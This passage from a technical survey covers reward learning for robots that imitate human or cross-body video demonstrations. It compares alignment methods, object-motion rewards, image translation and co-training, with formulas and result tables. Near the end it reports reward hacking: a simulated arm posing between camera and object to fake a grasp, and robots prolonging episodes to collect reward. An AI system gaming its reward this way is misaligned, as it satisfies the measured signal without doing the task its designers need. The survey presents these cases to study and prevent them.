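| Finishes quickly | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 6 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 3.58 |
| Stops at 1 cm | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 17 | 5 | 17 | 0.05 |
| Starts slowly and runs out of time | 0 0 0 1 1 1 2 3 4 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 0.23 |
| Does everything backwards | 6 6 6 5 4 3 2 1 0 | 42 | 32 | 12 | 0.005 |

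The timetable and optimal transport favour the slow learner that never finishes, because they reward spending a third of the time at each of the three positions. Optimal transport also gives the backward learner the same score as the one that finishes quickly. DTW detects the reversal, but it scores stopping at 1 cm slightly better than finishing. A block that stops there matches the second frame perfectly and is penalised only for the last step, whereas the learner that finishes has to pass through four positions missing from the demonstration.

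Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, constructed similar cases in a small grid world and then showed that the same failures occur in training. One existing repair, TemporalOT, restricts optimal transport to frames at about the same moment in both videos. As *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) explains, it also compares short runs of frames instead of single ones:

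$$\tilde c(s_i,s_j^e)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{h=0}^{k-1}c(s_{i+h},s_{j+h}^e)$$

Here $s_i$ is a frame of the learner, $s_j^e$ a frame of the expert, $c$ the ordinary distance and $k$ the number of frames in a run. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a restriction reduces spurious matches while tolerating modest differences in speed. But as the restriction tightens, TemporalOT's results approach those in the table's timetable column. TemporalOT then rejects the backward learner and still prefers the slow one.

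Huey and colleagues propose a reward called ORCA, which measures how well the learner has covered the demonstration's frames in order. They convert the distance between learner frame t and demonstration frame j into a match p between 0 and 1, and then build up the coverage q one frame at a time:

$$p_j(t)=e^{-\lambda d(o_t,\tilde o_j)},\qquad q_j(t)=\max\big(q_j(t-1),\;p_j(t)\,q_{j-1}(t)\big),\qquad r_t=p_n(t)\,q_{n-1}(t)$$

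To cover frame j, the learner must match it after covering the frames before it. Coverage never falls, so the learner can move on at any speed. The reward also requires a match with the last frame at the current step, which encourages the learner to finish early and keep matching that frame. In the table, with λ = 1, ORCA scores the learner that finishes much higher than the others.

ORCA also did best in training. Huey and colleagues took ten simulated manipulation tasks, kept the first fifth of each demonstration at normal speed and sped up the rest by a factor of five to ten. As a fraction of the expert's return, the learner's return averaged 0.50 with ORCA, 0.11 with TemporalOT, 0.04 with ordinary optimal transport and 0.01 with DTW. A simple rule that switches to the next frame whenever the current match exceeds a threshold scored 0.16, more than any of the older matching methods.

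ORCA can still reward an agent that skips a step, because a step can be partly covered. In the stick-and-bottle task, the arm starts close to the stick, so it partly matches the early frames without grasping anything. An agent trained only on ORCA went straight to the bottle and pushed it without the stick. Training on TemporalOT for the first half of training corrected this, since that reward makes the agent spend time on every stage. On demonstrations at normal speed, the average score was 0.57 with this pretraining and 0.33 without it.

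When the bodies differ, the demonstration may also contain frames that the learner can never match, a problem that Huey and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose a hand sweeps three blocks at once for ten frames, and a gripper that carries one block at a time matches each of those frames to at most 0.1. The coverage after those frames is then at most 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, so the reward practically vanishes. A designer can avoid this by keeping only frames that both bodies pass through, such as those showing the zone empty or full.

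Optimal transport is more useful when the clips are short. In *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution*, Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2024) used it to match human clips to parts of a robot video. Their program, RHyME, cuts the robot video into short windows, retrieves the closest human clip for each, and joins the clips in the robot's order, so the order within each clip matters less. They then trained a policy on these artificial human demonstrations and the robot's real actions, without rewards or trial and error. Given new human videos, the policy completed over 50% more tasks than earlier methods.

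Kedia and colleagues also tried a distance based on the TCC cycle. They expected it to fail when the human and the robot work at different speeds or in different styles, or when several robot frames correspond to one human frame, for example because the person uses both hands and the robot has one arm. XIRL may fail in the same cases, because it relies on the same kind of match.

Other methods learn progress from the order of frames within a video, so they don't have to match two videos. Wang and colleagues describe Rank2Reward, which learns to rank the frames of demonstrations by time. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns the time distance between frames, and human videos improved its policies even when there was little footage from the learner's own environment. TimeRewarder has trouble with tasks with frequent back-and-forth motion. Sweeping is such a task, because the gripper goes back for the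 next block after each one and briefly looks as it did earlier.

### Several possible partners, or none

Liu and Song (*BATCH*, 2026) address repeated and missing stages. They align human and robot videos of the same task with an extended form of TCC, then DTW. In one task the robot repeats a cycle of four phases six or seven times per recording, so a frame has several correct matches. The average of those matches may not be a correct match itself, like the middle frame in the numerical example.

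Their encoder therefore keeps several candidate matches apart. It approximates the matching weights with a mixture of bell curves over time, each of which has its own soft nearest neighbour and its own cycle back. For frame i, $\ell_i$ is the average cycle error over the candidates, with a term for their uncertainty. A small network also estimates a weight $b_i$ between 0 and 1 for whether the frame has a partner at all, and the loss is

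$$L_i=b_i\,\ell_i+\frac{1-b_i}{\ell_i}$$

When b is near 1, training pushes the frame to return to its starting point. When b is near 0, a larger error lowers the loss, so training doesn't push the encoder to create a false match for the frame. This could suit a gripper's return trips, which have no counterpart in a video of a single sweep.

Liu and Song tested the alignment on the repeating task and on placing a cup on a saucer. People worked about twice as fast as the robot on the first task and 3.4 times as fast on the second. The table shows the percentage of matched frames that belonged to the same phase. Some of the human videos were filmed in the robot's setting and others in new places.

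| Matching method | Repeating task, same setting | Repeating task, new places | Cup, same setting | Cup, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended TCC with DTW | 69.0 | 57.8 | 64.8 | 71.7 |
| Extended TCC without DTW | 61.8 | 24.7 | 61.9 | 70.8 |
| General image features with DTW | 39.4 | 42.3 | 48.9 | 22.1 |
| Share of time elapsed | 34.9 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 |

Matching by the share of time elapsed is sometimes no better than chance, which is 25% for four equally long phases. The learned features usually help more than DTW, except on the repeating task in new places, where both are needed. Adding hand or gripper positions raised the result for the cup to 79.2% in the same setting, but lowered the result for the repeating task, where people and the robot moved differently, from 69.0% to 43.7%.

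*BATCH* uses the alignment to pair training data for a model that predicts video and actions, not to compute a reward. Its policies did on average 45% better in unfamiliar settings than policies trained on human and robot data without learning to predict the robot's video from the aligned human video. Replacing the aligned pairs with random ones made the results worse. About 30% to 40% of the matches were in the wrong phase, and such errors would probably do more harm in a reward, because a learner can seek out the mismatches. Liu and Song expect the alignment to work less well when the two bodies use substantially different strategies or do the steps in a different order.

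### When some demonstrations fail

All of XIRL's training videos ended in success. Real collections also include videos of people who drop things or give up. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) reports that such videos damage both parts of XIRL's method.

Suppose an encoder returns the number of blocks in the zone, and equal shares of the demonstrations end with zero, one, two and three blocks there. The goal embedding g, the average over the last frames, is then 1.5. The squared distance to the goal is 0.25 with one or two blocks in the zone and 2.25 with none or all three, so a learner that finishes the task would get the same low reward as one that hasn't started.

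Failed attempts also make the alignment worse, because they may lack the later stages of the task. TCC still trains the encoder so that each frame, when matched to the other video and back, returns to itself. The encoder can achieve this by matching the end of a failure with the end of a success, so that being near the end of the video counts as progress.

To isolate this second problem, Mattson and colleagues gave XIRL a set of true goal images, so that g was correct. They trained the encoder on 200 videos for each of three bodies, with equal numbers of videos for each number of blocks swept in, and then trained the medium stick on the resulting reward. The stick did not get any blocks near the zone. When the encoder was trained on the same number of videos, all successful, the stick quickly swept in all three blocks and did better than one trained on the true reward. The reward learned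 from the mixed videos rose at the end of a failed attempt, much as it did at the end of a successful one.

Having someone judge the quality of the videos can recover part of this loss. Mattson and colleagues compared three kinds of judgement, using a program to generate all the judgements from the true reward instead of asking people.

**Preferences.** The labeller says which of two videos is better. A network $\hat r$ then learns a reward for each frame, without a goal embedding, so that the better video gets the higher total:

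$$P(v_i\text{ is better than }v_j)=\frac{e^{\sum_{s\in v_i}\hat r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in v_i}\hat r(s)}+e^{\sum_{s\in v_j}\hat r(s)}}$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, this probability is 0.73, and training raises it when the first video is indeed the better one.

In the triplet method, the labeller ranks three videos. Training pulls the embeddings of the best two together and pushes the third away. The reward is again the distance to the goal.

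The labeller sorts the videos into buckets of similar quality, and only videos within the same bucket are compared. This way, TCC aligns failed attempts with similar failures, so their last frames no longer need to match a completed task.

The next table gives the results for the medium stick. Kendall's τ shows how well each reward ranked 400 unseen videos of mixed quality.

| Training | Judgements | Kendall's τ | What the learner achieved |
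|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | None | 0.78 | Best result, with all three blocks swept in quickly |
| Preferences | 5,000 pairs | 0.80 | Much better than XIRL on mixed videos, but tended to stop after two blocks |
| Quality buckets | About 600 grades | 0.52 | Slightly worse than preferences |
| Triplets | 4,000 batches of 32 | 0.44 | Poor |
| XIRL, mixed videos | None | 0.61 | No block near the zone |

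No method that learned from mixed videos matched training on successful ones alone. Preferences and buckets came closest, and buckets needed far fewer judgements. However, the labels were unusually good because the program sorted the videos into 18 groups without errors, which a person could hardly do by eye. A coarser scale might work less well. Triplets had done well in earlier research, and Mattson and colleagues suggest that the mixed videos or their simpler distance measure may explain why triplets did worse here.

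The ranking scores are a poor guide to which reward works. XIRL on mixed videos had better ranking scores than the bucket method, yet its learner achieved almost nothing. A reward can rank finished videos fairly well and still mislead an agent in a small part of the task that every attempt has to pass through. The preference reward, which had the highest τ, rose in steps when blocks entered the zone and gave little guidance in between.

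### Learning progress from human successes and robot failures

Failed attempts become useful once their outcome is known. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, first released as *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, train a progress model on human videos and then adapt it with a robot's successes and failures. For a video that ends at time T, the target value at time t is

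$$V_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\,r_T$$

where $r_T$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. With γ = 0.99, a frame ten steps before a success has the value 0.90, and a frame ten steps before a failure has −0.90. Unlike the distance to an average last frame, this target gives the ends of good and bad attempts opposite values.

The model receives general image features and the recent movement of points in three dimensions. Human and robot actions also share a simple format, which gives the position and direction of the wrist and one number for how far the hand is closed. The value depends on how many steps remain, so a slow robot should score lower than a person at the same stage. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted the model using 400 attempts, recorded while the robot practised on its own for about three hours before learning any particular task.

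The progress value is used to choose corrections for the robot's failures, rather than as an ordinary reward for trial and error. When the robot fails, a program proposes several other actions for the moments before the failure. A second model, also trained on human videos, predicts where each action would lead, and the progress model picks the most promising outcome. The policy then trains on the action that led to it. After two rounds of 20 new attempts per task, average success over seven tasks on two real robots was 81%, compared with 40% for policies that had only copied 25 demonstrations per task.

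Chen and colleagues also tested the rankings directly. They returned a robot to 30 failed states and had it try three corrections from each. The robot recovered in 19 of the 30 trials with the highest-ranked correction, 10 with a middle-ranked one and 1 with the lowest-ranked. This is better evidence than a smooth progress curve, because the model had to distinguish between actions that start from the same image. But the experiment tests the progress model and the prediction model together.

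On one robot's five tasks, the full method had an average success rate of 85.3%. This fell to 65.3% without the three hours of general practice and to 52.0% without the human videos. Replacing the human videos with an equally large set of robot recordings lowered it to 61.3%, perhaps because the human videos showed more kinds of objects and rooms.

The model still didn't always detect when a task had become impossible. In eight failed attempts, the scene had changed so much that no action could have completed the task. The program should have rejected every correction for these attempts, but it kept 18% of the frames for training. The progress value and the visual similarity to successful attempts didn't always show that the change was permanent.

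## Translating the demonstrator's body or tracking only the objects

XIRL's encoder has to learn which differences between a hand and a gripper don't matter. A designer can instead remove those differences before the comparison, either by redrawing one body as the other or by ignoring both bodies and scoring only how the objects move.

### Redrawing the person as the robot

Smith, Dhawan and colleagues (2019), in *AVID*, taught a Sawyer robot arm to operate a coffee machine from videos of a person doing it. They turned the human frames into pictures of the robot with CycleGAN, a method that learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. One network, G, turns human images into robot images, and another, F, does the reverse. Both train against discriminators, as the Motion GAN's generator does. A further loss penalises round trips that don't return to the original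 image:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb E\,\lVert x-F(G(x))\rVert_1+\mathbb E\,\lVert y-G(F(y))\rVert_1$$

Here x is a human image, y is a robot image, and 𝔼 is the average over the collection.

As with temporal cycle consistency, a successful round trip doesn't guarantee a correct match. G could turn every closed hand into an open gripper and every open hand into a closed gripper, and F could undo the swap. Every image would return to itself and every translation would look like a real robot, but all the grasps would be reversed. Smith and colleagues made such errors less likely by using human and robot images with similar body shapes and a similar perspective.

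Making coffee has three stages: picking up the cup, placing it in the machine and pressing the button. The user marks the frames that end each stage in the human videos. The translated versions of these frames are the positive examples for that stage's classifier, and all other robot images are negative examples. The reward for a stage is the log of the probability that its classifier gives to the current image.

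When that probability exceeds 0.8, the program prompts a person to confirm success with a key press. If the person rejects the attempt, the image becomes a new negative example, which helps correct errors caused by flawed translations. If the probability stays below 0.8, the robot uses the previous stage's classifier to work its way back and try again. Apart from confirming success, a person has to step in only for problems such as a fallen cup.

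The coffee task took about 20 minutes of filming, about 180 minutes of robot time and 131 key presses. The filming produced 30 demonstrations and some footage of a person moving aimlessly. The robot then succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, although it only had to come within 5 cm above the button, from where a programmed movement could press it. In a second task, taking a cup out of a closed drawer, it succeeded in 7 of 10. A policy that copied demonstrations recorded by steering the robot succeeded in 9 trials of the coffee task and 4 of the cup task.

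When Smith and colleagues used whole translated videos instead of selected frames, the robot completed neither task. They attribute this partly to flaws in the translations, though this version also used a different learning method and no separate stages. Even among the selected frames, one had the gripper in the wrong place and another had a deformed cup.

### Redrawing the learner as the expert

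In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) translate in the opposite direction. Their method, XIPER, redraws the learner's frames to look like the expert's world, then measures how well they fit the expert's videos. Its two networks are trained in advance and left unchanged while the learner practises.

The first network is a translator, T, which learns from footage of random actions in both worlds. Its training solves

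$$\min_T\max_f\ \mathbb E\,f(T(o))-\mathbb E\,f(o')+\lambda\,\mathbb E\,c(o,T(o))$$

where o is a learner's frame and o′ is a frame from the expert's world. A critic network, f, learns to give translated frames higher scores than real ones, and T learns to remove that difference. The cost c, with weight λ, discourages unnecessary changes. Ideally, T changes the colour of a leg and leaves its position alone.

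The second network learns only from expert videos and predicts each frame from the previous 16. The reward is the log of the probability, or likelihood, that it assigns to the learner's translated frame:

$$r_t=\ln p\big(T(o_t)\mid T(o_{t-16}),\dots,T(o_{t-1})\big)$$

The learner therefore gets more reward when it moves as the expert would have moved next. Small translation errors can greatly reduce this reward. Suppose the model divides a frame into 100 patches and gives each a probability of 0.9, so the reward is 100 × ln 0.9 ≈ −10.5. If the translator gets five patches wrong and their probability drops to 0.1, the reward falls to −21.5, even though the learner moved correctly.

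The log of a probability is never positive, so if episodes can end early, this reward, like −D, favours ending them early. Yang and colleagues also add an exploration bonus. Removing the bonus improved performance on some tasks but made it much worse for a simulated running figure.

The experiments used 11 simulated tasks, with 50 episodes of footage per task from each world. The agents learned from camera images for up to 10 million steps without the true reward. In eight tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and catching a ball in a cup, the expert was orange and the learner grey. In the other three, the learner had a thicker body, which also changed how it moved. XIPER outperformed the other methods on most tasks (9 of 12 according to Yang and colleagues, although they list only 11).

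The eight colour tasks are a weak test of translation, because VIPER, which uses the same kind of reward without a translator, also did reasonably well on them. VIPER failed with the thicker bodies. The evidence that translation helps with a change of body therefore comes mostly from three tasks, two of which use the same cart and pole. Two adversarial methods, which train a classifier to distinguish the learner from the expert, did poorly on both sets of tasks. One was a rebuilt version of Stadie and colleagues' third-person imitation.

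The gap between a person and a robot is much wider than any of these. The grey figure has the same joints as the orange one, and a thick pole can lean at every angle a thin one can. But a two-fingered gripper has no motion that corresponds to a palm sweeping three blocks at once.

Random footage is also a problem because a gripper moving at random will rarely gather three blocks in a zone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such footage may not cover precise or long tasks. Smith and colleagues reduced the problem by rearranging the scene between recordings, for example putting the cup in the gripper.

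Yang and colleagues also applied XIPER to footage of a real robot arm reaching for a target, using expert videos only from simulation. On random episodes from the real arm, XIPER's reward rose and fell with the true reward. They did not train the arm, so the test doesn't show whether a learner would exploit errors in the translation.

### What a translator can invent or erase

In simulation, mediocre translators were good enough for some movement tasks that tolerate errors, but pole balancing failed completely. A blurred leg may still show which way a figure is running, while an error of a few degrees in the pole's angle changes which way the cart should move.

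On the real arm, the translator removed cables and other hardware that didn't exist in the simulation. This was useful because the cables didn't matter. But the training only compares collections of images, without information about which objects the task needs, so a translator might also remove a block that seldom appears in the expert's footage or add one that often does. A learner could then be rewarded for a block that exists only in the translated image.

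Newer systems use video generators to turn a human video into a robot video. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Embodiment Gap*, describe each video by two codes. The task code comes from a written description, the hand's motion and the objects' paths. The body code comes from a still picture of the hand or gripper. The system learns by reconstructing each video from its own two codes, so it needs no pairs of human and robot videos. Extra losses reduce the information the codes share. To make a robot video, the system combines the task code of a human video with the robot's body code.

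The new system's videos looked more consistent than those from two other approaches, but this doesn't establish that the robot could carry out the movements. A general video editor often drew a humanoid hand instead of the requested robot. A program that erased the person and pasted in a rendered robot got the shape right, but the result looked artificial.

In a test closer to robot control, Li and colleagues trained a policy on the translated videos to make a simulated humanoid grasp a can. Its total error on unseen robot recordings was 0.189, compared with 0.201 for a policy trained on aligned human and robot data. They show videos of successful attempts but give no success rate. A designer who uses such a video as a goal template should therefore check the objects' positions against the human video in every frame, or at least at the end of each stage.

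Translation is difficult even between two robots. *UniLatent* (2026) reports that a diffusion-based image generator distorted the links and joints of robot arms in difficult poses. Masking out the robot removed the places where the gripper touched the object. A third method was the most faithful of those tried, but it still made errors around the wrist, the gripper opening and the objects.

*UniLatent* matches features instead of redrawing pictures. A simulator renders about 100,000 pairs of pictures in which two robots hold their grippers in the same position, seen by the same camera. An encoder for the first robot learns to produce the features that a fixed encoder gives for the second. A policy trained this way on one arm's demonstrations succeeded in 76.0% of trials on two other arms, compared with 44.5% for a policy trained on redrawn pictures. Both versions used the same matched encoder,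 so the difference comes mainly from the redrawing.

These policies copied demonstrations, but a reward computed from redrawn pictures would be vulnerable to the same errors. Feature matching, too, has limits, having been tested so far only on arms with two-jaw grippers. *UniLatent* notes that a many-fingered hand would need further work on matching movements and contacts.

### Rewarding the motion of the objects

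If the task is to move blocks, the reward can depend only on how the blocks move, not on the hand or the gripper. GraphIRL replaces pixels with boxes, but it still includes a box for the hand or gripper. HuDOR, the method introduced in *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (Guzey, Dai and colleagues, 2024), bases the reward only on the object.

1. A person names the object in words, such as "green music box". A segmentation model, which finds the pixels belonging to an object, marks it in the first frame.
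2. The program places N points on the object, and a tracking model called CoTracker follows them through the video.
3. The program averages how far the points have moved since the first frame. It does this for the human video and for the robot's attempt.
4. The reward at each step is the distance between the two averages, with a minus sign.

With $p_i^t$ for the position of point i in frame t, this gives

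$$\delta^t=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p_i^t-p_i^1\big),\qquad r_t=-\lVert\delta_R^t-\delta_H^t\rVert$$

where R stands for the robot and H for the human. Suppose the person's block has moved 60 pixels to the right, while the robot's has moved 40 to the right and 15 down. The averages differ by (−20, −15) if upward is positive, so the reward is −25. If the robot only mimes the push, its block hasn't moved and the reward is −60. A motion template would have given the mime a good score.

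Comparing individual points works less well, because point 5 may lie on a corner of the box in one video and in the middle of the lid in the other. Averaging avoids this problem but misses rotation. If a box turns on the spot, its points move in opposite directions and their average movement stays at zero. For the music box, Guzey and colleagues therefore added the average cross product of each point's current and original position relative to the centre. For a rotation by angle θ in the image, this is proportional to sin θ. It grows up to a quarter turn and then shrinks, so 30 and 150 degrees give the same value.

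HuDOR was tested on a robot hand with four fingers. A headset recorded the person's fingertip positions during a single demonstration, and the robot began by replaying them. This mostly failed because the robot's hand differs from a person's and the headset made errors, so the robot used the reward to learn corrections in up to an hour of practice. The table compares HuDOR with policies that copied recordings of people without further practice. It lists successes in 10 trials for the first three tasks and how far the piece of paper moved for the last.

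| Method | Picking up bread | Sliding and lifting a card | Opening a music box | Sliding paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one demonstration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 cm |
| Copying 30 demonstrations | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 cm |
| Copying, with a 3D scan of the scene as input | 3 | 0 | 0 | 12 cm |
| HuDOR, one demonstration and practice | 8 | 7 | 6 | 17.3 cm |

Part of the advantage comes from practice, which none of the copied policies had. Guzey and colleagues therefore also had the robot practise with a reward based on optimal transport between image features. This reward worked about as well on the paper, which fills much of the picture, but failed on the music box, where the camera was close and the difference between the hands was more visible.

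HuDOR requires the person to demonstrate in the robot's own scene and the designer to choose which finger movements the robot may vary. Its reward compares the person's and robot's videos at the same time step. This suits a robot that replays the person's movements, but not a gripper that sweeps one block at a time while the person sweeps all three. For the sweeping task, the designer could score only the last few frames, as Guzey and colleagues did for the music box.

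An object's path through three-dimensional space contains more information than its path through a picture. In *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025) reward a simulated robot for moving the object through the positions and orientations in the human video, then run the trained policy on a real robot. They also take the person's hand pose from just before manipulation begins and use it as the starting pose for practice. This helps because object rewards generally give little guidance on how to reach the object, which doesn't move until the hand touches it.

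### Learning how objects usually move

A designer can also learn object motion from videos of many people in many kitchens instead of one demonstration. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, collected head-camera videos whose labels matched a task, such as opening a microwave. They trained a network to predict where points on the object will move next, given the image, the points' positions and the fraction of the video that has passed. They subtracted the average motion of the background to remove most of the effect of head movements.

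The reward measures whether the object moves in the predicted direction. For each point, the program compares the predicted movement Δp with the observed movement Δq:

$$r=\max\left(\frac{\Delta p\cdot\Delta q}{\lVert\Delta p\rVert\,\lVert\Delta q\rVert},\,0\right)$$

If the prediction is (5, 0) and the point moves by (4, 3), the reward is 20/25 = 0.8. If the point moves in the opposite direction, the reward is 0. Since the prediction starts from the robot's own image, this method doesn't need a goal image or a match between the frames of two videos.

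The formula ignores how far the point moves, so a robot could push a microwave door back and forth and earn 1 on every second step. Over 100 steps it would earn 50, while a robot that opens the door perfectly in 20 steps would earn 20. Verghese and Atkeson saw their robot keep handling objects to avoid ending the episode. They subtracted 1 from the reward at every step, which in this example changes the totals to −50 and 0. This fix is safe as long as success is the only way to end an episode early.

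For each of three tasks, a policy first learned from 10 demonstrations recorded by steering the robot, then practised for 100 episodes, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The results are averages over three training runs, with 20 trials each.

| Reward used in practice | Opening a microwave | Folding a cloth | Wiping a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before practice) | 45.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
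| VIP | 23.3% | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Predicted object motion | 76.7% | 73.3% | 56.7% |

Practising with VIP made the policies worse. In one cloth-folding run, the robot learned to move its arm straight to the far corner, where the goal picture showed it, and stop there without picking up the cloth. In a failed microwave attempt, the robot missed the handle but still pulled back. VIP gave this some reward, while the motion-based method gave none because the door never moved.

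The comparison somewhat favours the newer method because it uses a separate network for each task, whereas one VIP network serves many. The task-specific networks take 12 to 48 hours to train. The newer method's advantage may also shrink with more training. In simulation, with 300,000 training steps instead of about 15,000, agents trained with either reward did about equally well at opening a cabinet, though those using VIP still did worse on the microwave task.

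### Where object motion is not enough

Some tasks, such as a wave or the robot face's smile, consist entirely of body movement and have no object to track. For these, the designer has to compare poses or motion templates, or redraw the body.

**The tracker can lose the object.** A hand may cover it, and a folded cloth can hide most of its own points. Verghese and Atkeson place a new grid of points when more than 30% of the points on the object disappear. This works for their reward because it only compares successive frames. But HuDOR's reward measures movement since the first frame, where new points have no position. Both methods also depend on finding the right object at the start, so it's worth checking the marked object before training.

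**Contact and force are mostly invisible.** A towel can follow the same path whether the robot presses it against the counter or drags it loosely over the crumbs. *DexDuet* (2026) adds two rewards for tasks that use two many-fingered hands. One compares the directions and spread of the robot's fingers around the object with those of the person's. The other encourages each region of the robot's hand to touch the object where the same region of the human hand did. If the robot has fewer fingers, only the matched ones count. These rewards describe the grip and the places of contact, but two grips that look the same can still differ in force.

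HuDOR's measure of average object movement can miss how the robot did the task, which may matter. The measure would be the same for a glass carried upright and one carried upside down. It also leaves out a vase that the robot's elbow knocks over, because the vase isn't tracked. The designer can add rotation, more objects or a speed limit, but has to think of each requirement in advance. Comparing whole images would at least detect the fallen vase, though not whether it mattered.

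### Training the policy on human video directly

A robot needs practice to learn from any of these rewards, but it may learn from human videos without practice. In co-training, a single policy learns to copy both human and robot movements. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, reconstructed over 28 hours of right-hand movement in three dimensions from 532 cooking videos in which several cameras had filmed the same scene. They treated a joint of the middle finger as the gripper's position, so the policy could learn human and robot movements in the same format.

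The six test tasks, including stacking, pouring and pulling, used objects and backgrounds that were not in the robot's training data. Each training environment had its own object and background and supplied 50 robot demonstrations.

| Robot demonstrations per task | Robot data only | With human videos |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 250 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

With the least robot data, human videos added 29.7 percentage points and helped more than another 100 robot demonstrations per task. With the most robot data, they added only 12.5 points.

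To achieve this gain, the human and robot parts of the network needed separate layers for reading and producing actions. With shared layers, the success rate with 150 demonstrations was 17.5%. Objects also had to appear at about the same size in both kinds of video. In a test with a spatula, badly mismatched sizes eliminated the gain.

Accurate hand positions mattered too. When a program estimated the hands from the head-worn camera alone, average success was 24.7%. Its estimates were off by 186 mm on average, but by only 16 mm after correction for the hand's overall position, rotation and size, so it got the hand's shape roughly right but often put it in the wrong place. Ordinary internet videos have only one camera, so current results with them would probably be closer to 24.7%.

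On five tasks, the robot-only policy got close to the object but missed by a few centimetres, which suggests that the human videos taught fine movements. For pouring, the evidence was inconclusive. Li and colleagues think the method may be less effective on complex tasks, where human and robot movements differ more.

Direct training is the better first choice if the robot can roughly copy the hand's path and someone can record a few hundred demonstrations. It avoids reward hacking and hundreds of failed attempts. Li and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning is hard to scale because of reward design and exploration.

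A reward is still worth building when copying demonstrations no longer improves the policy and practice is easy to run. The four-fingered hand opened the music box only after practice, and practice improved the microwave policy without more demonstrations. The two approaches can also be combined by training a policy on human and robot data, then correcting its remaining errors through practice with a reward. Li and colleagues suggest this use for their policies but did not test it.

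### Choosing by the kind of difference

The table gives a starting point for each kind of difference between the demonstrator and the learner. If several rows apply, the designer should start with the lowest one.

| Difference | Try first | Check before training |
|---|---|---|
| Only colour or texture | A motion template or a video model, without translation | Whether good attempts still score higher than bad ones |
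| Same joints, but thicker or thinner parts | Translating the learner's frames | Small angles and thin parts in the translated frames |
| Two robot arms with similar grippers | Matching features on paired renderings | Whether the features show the gripper opening and the contacts |
| A human hand and a gripper that can move the objects in the same way | Object motion | Whether the tracker keeps the object when the gripper covers it |
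| A human hand and a many-fingered robot hand | Object motion, starting from the person's hand pose, with contact rewards if the grip matters | Whether a weak grip earns as much as a firm one |
| Bodies that need different strategies, such as one sweep or three | Final object positions or a learned measure of progress | Whether halfway states from the learner's strategy get sensible scores |
| Any difference, in a task without objects | Poses or motion templates for the parts that both bodies have | Whether parts that the learner lacks dominate the distance |

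## Testing the reward before and during training

Each check in that table covers one way two bodies can differ. A reward can pass all of them and still fail once a learner trains on it, because training searches for any behavior that scores well, and the designer's test videos rarely include the behavior it finds.

An early case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Amodei, Christiano and Ray. In its method, a person repeatedly picks the better of two short clips, a program fits a reward to these choices, and the agent trains on that reward. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes this to people judging the robot from a single camera perspective. The OpenAI researchers added thick white lines to the scene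 to make depth easier to judge, which fixed this particular problem.

An untrained robot probably rarely holds its hand in exactly that spot. In ordinary clips, a hand that covers the object may well be a fair sign of a grasp. The sign became worthless when training repeatedly produced the one pose in which it was wrong.

A vision-language model used to judge success can fail in the same way. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm to fit a nut over a peg, using the model's judgment of success as the only reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often classified the task as complete before the nut was in place, in some cases as soon as the arm had picked it up.

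### A faithful score and a useful score

In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two properties of a score that need different tests. A score is faithful if it matches how far the task has advanced, and useful if a policy trained on it improves. Suppose true progress at three moments is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and a model scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These scores are much too low, but they rise at the right times, so they can still guide a learner. An accurate model, on the other hand, may be too slow to score every step. Training results also depend on exploration, the policy's architecture and how the scene resets between attempts, so a better policy doesn't prove that the score is faithful.

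A score must be more accurate for training an agent than for selecting finished videos. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones for a dataset. Within an attempt, scores followed its course from start to finish more closely than they followed the actual state of the task. Such errors matter less for selection, which needs only the right order, than for training, where the agent will learn to exploit them.

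An unreliable score at every step can be worse than a plain success signal. One task in the real-robot experiments with RARM, the method that rewards progress along a single demonstration, was to hand an object from one arm to the other. The policy succeeded in 2 of 30 trials before practice. After 90 practice attempts, it succeeded in 14 with a plain success signal but in only 5 with the reward model Robometer.

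### Plot the score on attempts with known outcomes

Before any training, the designer of the sweeping task should record at least four attempts by the gripper: a success, a failure, a stall, and a reversal, in which a block leaves the zone again. The designer should then plot the score over time, with the true number of blocks in the zone plotted below it.

Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer, look for a progress curve that drops sharply after an irreversible error such as a spill, levels off when the robot stalls, and stays low throughout when the robot smoothly does something other than what the instruction asks. *Event2Reward* includes good templates for recordings to test this. In one, a real robot tries for 26.4 seconds to grasp a fork before making further progress, so the curve should stay flat during that time and then rise. In a simulated one, a moka pot falls behind the stove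 and stays there, so the curve should fall and not recover.

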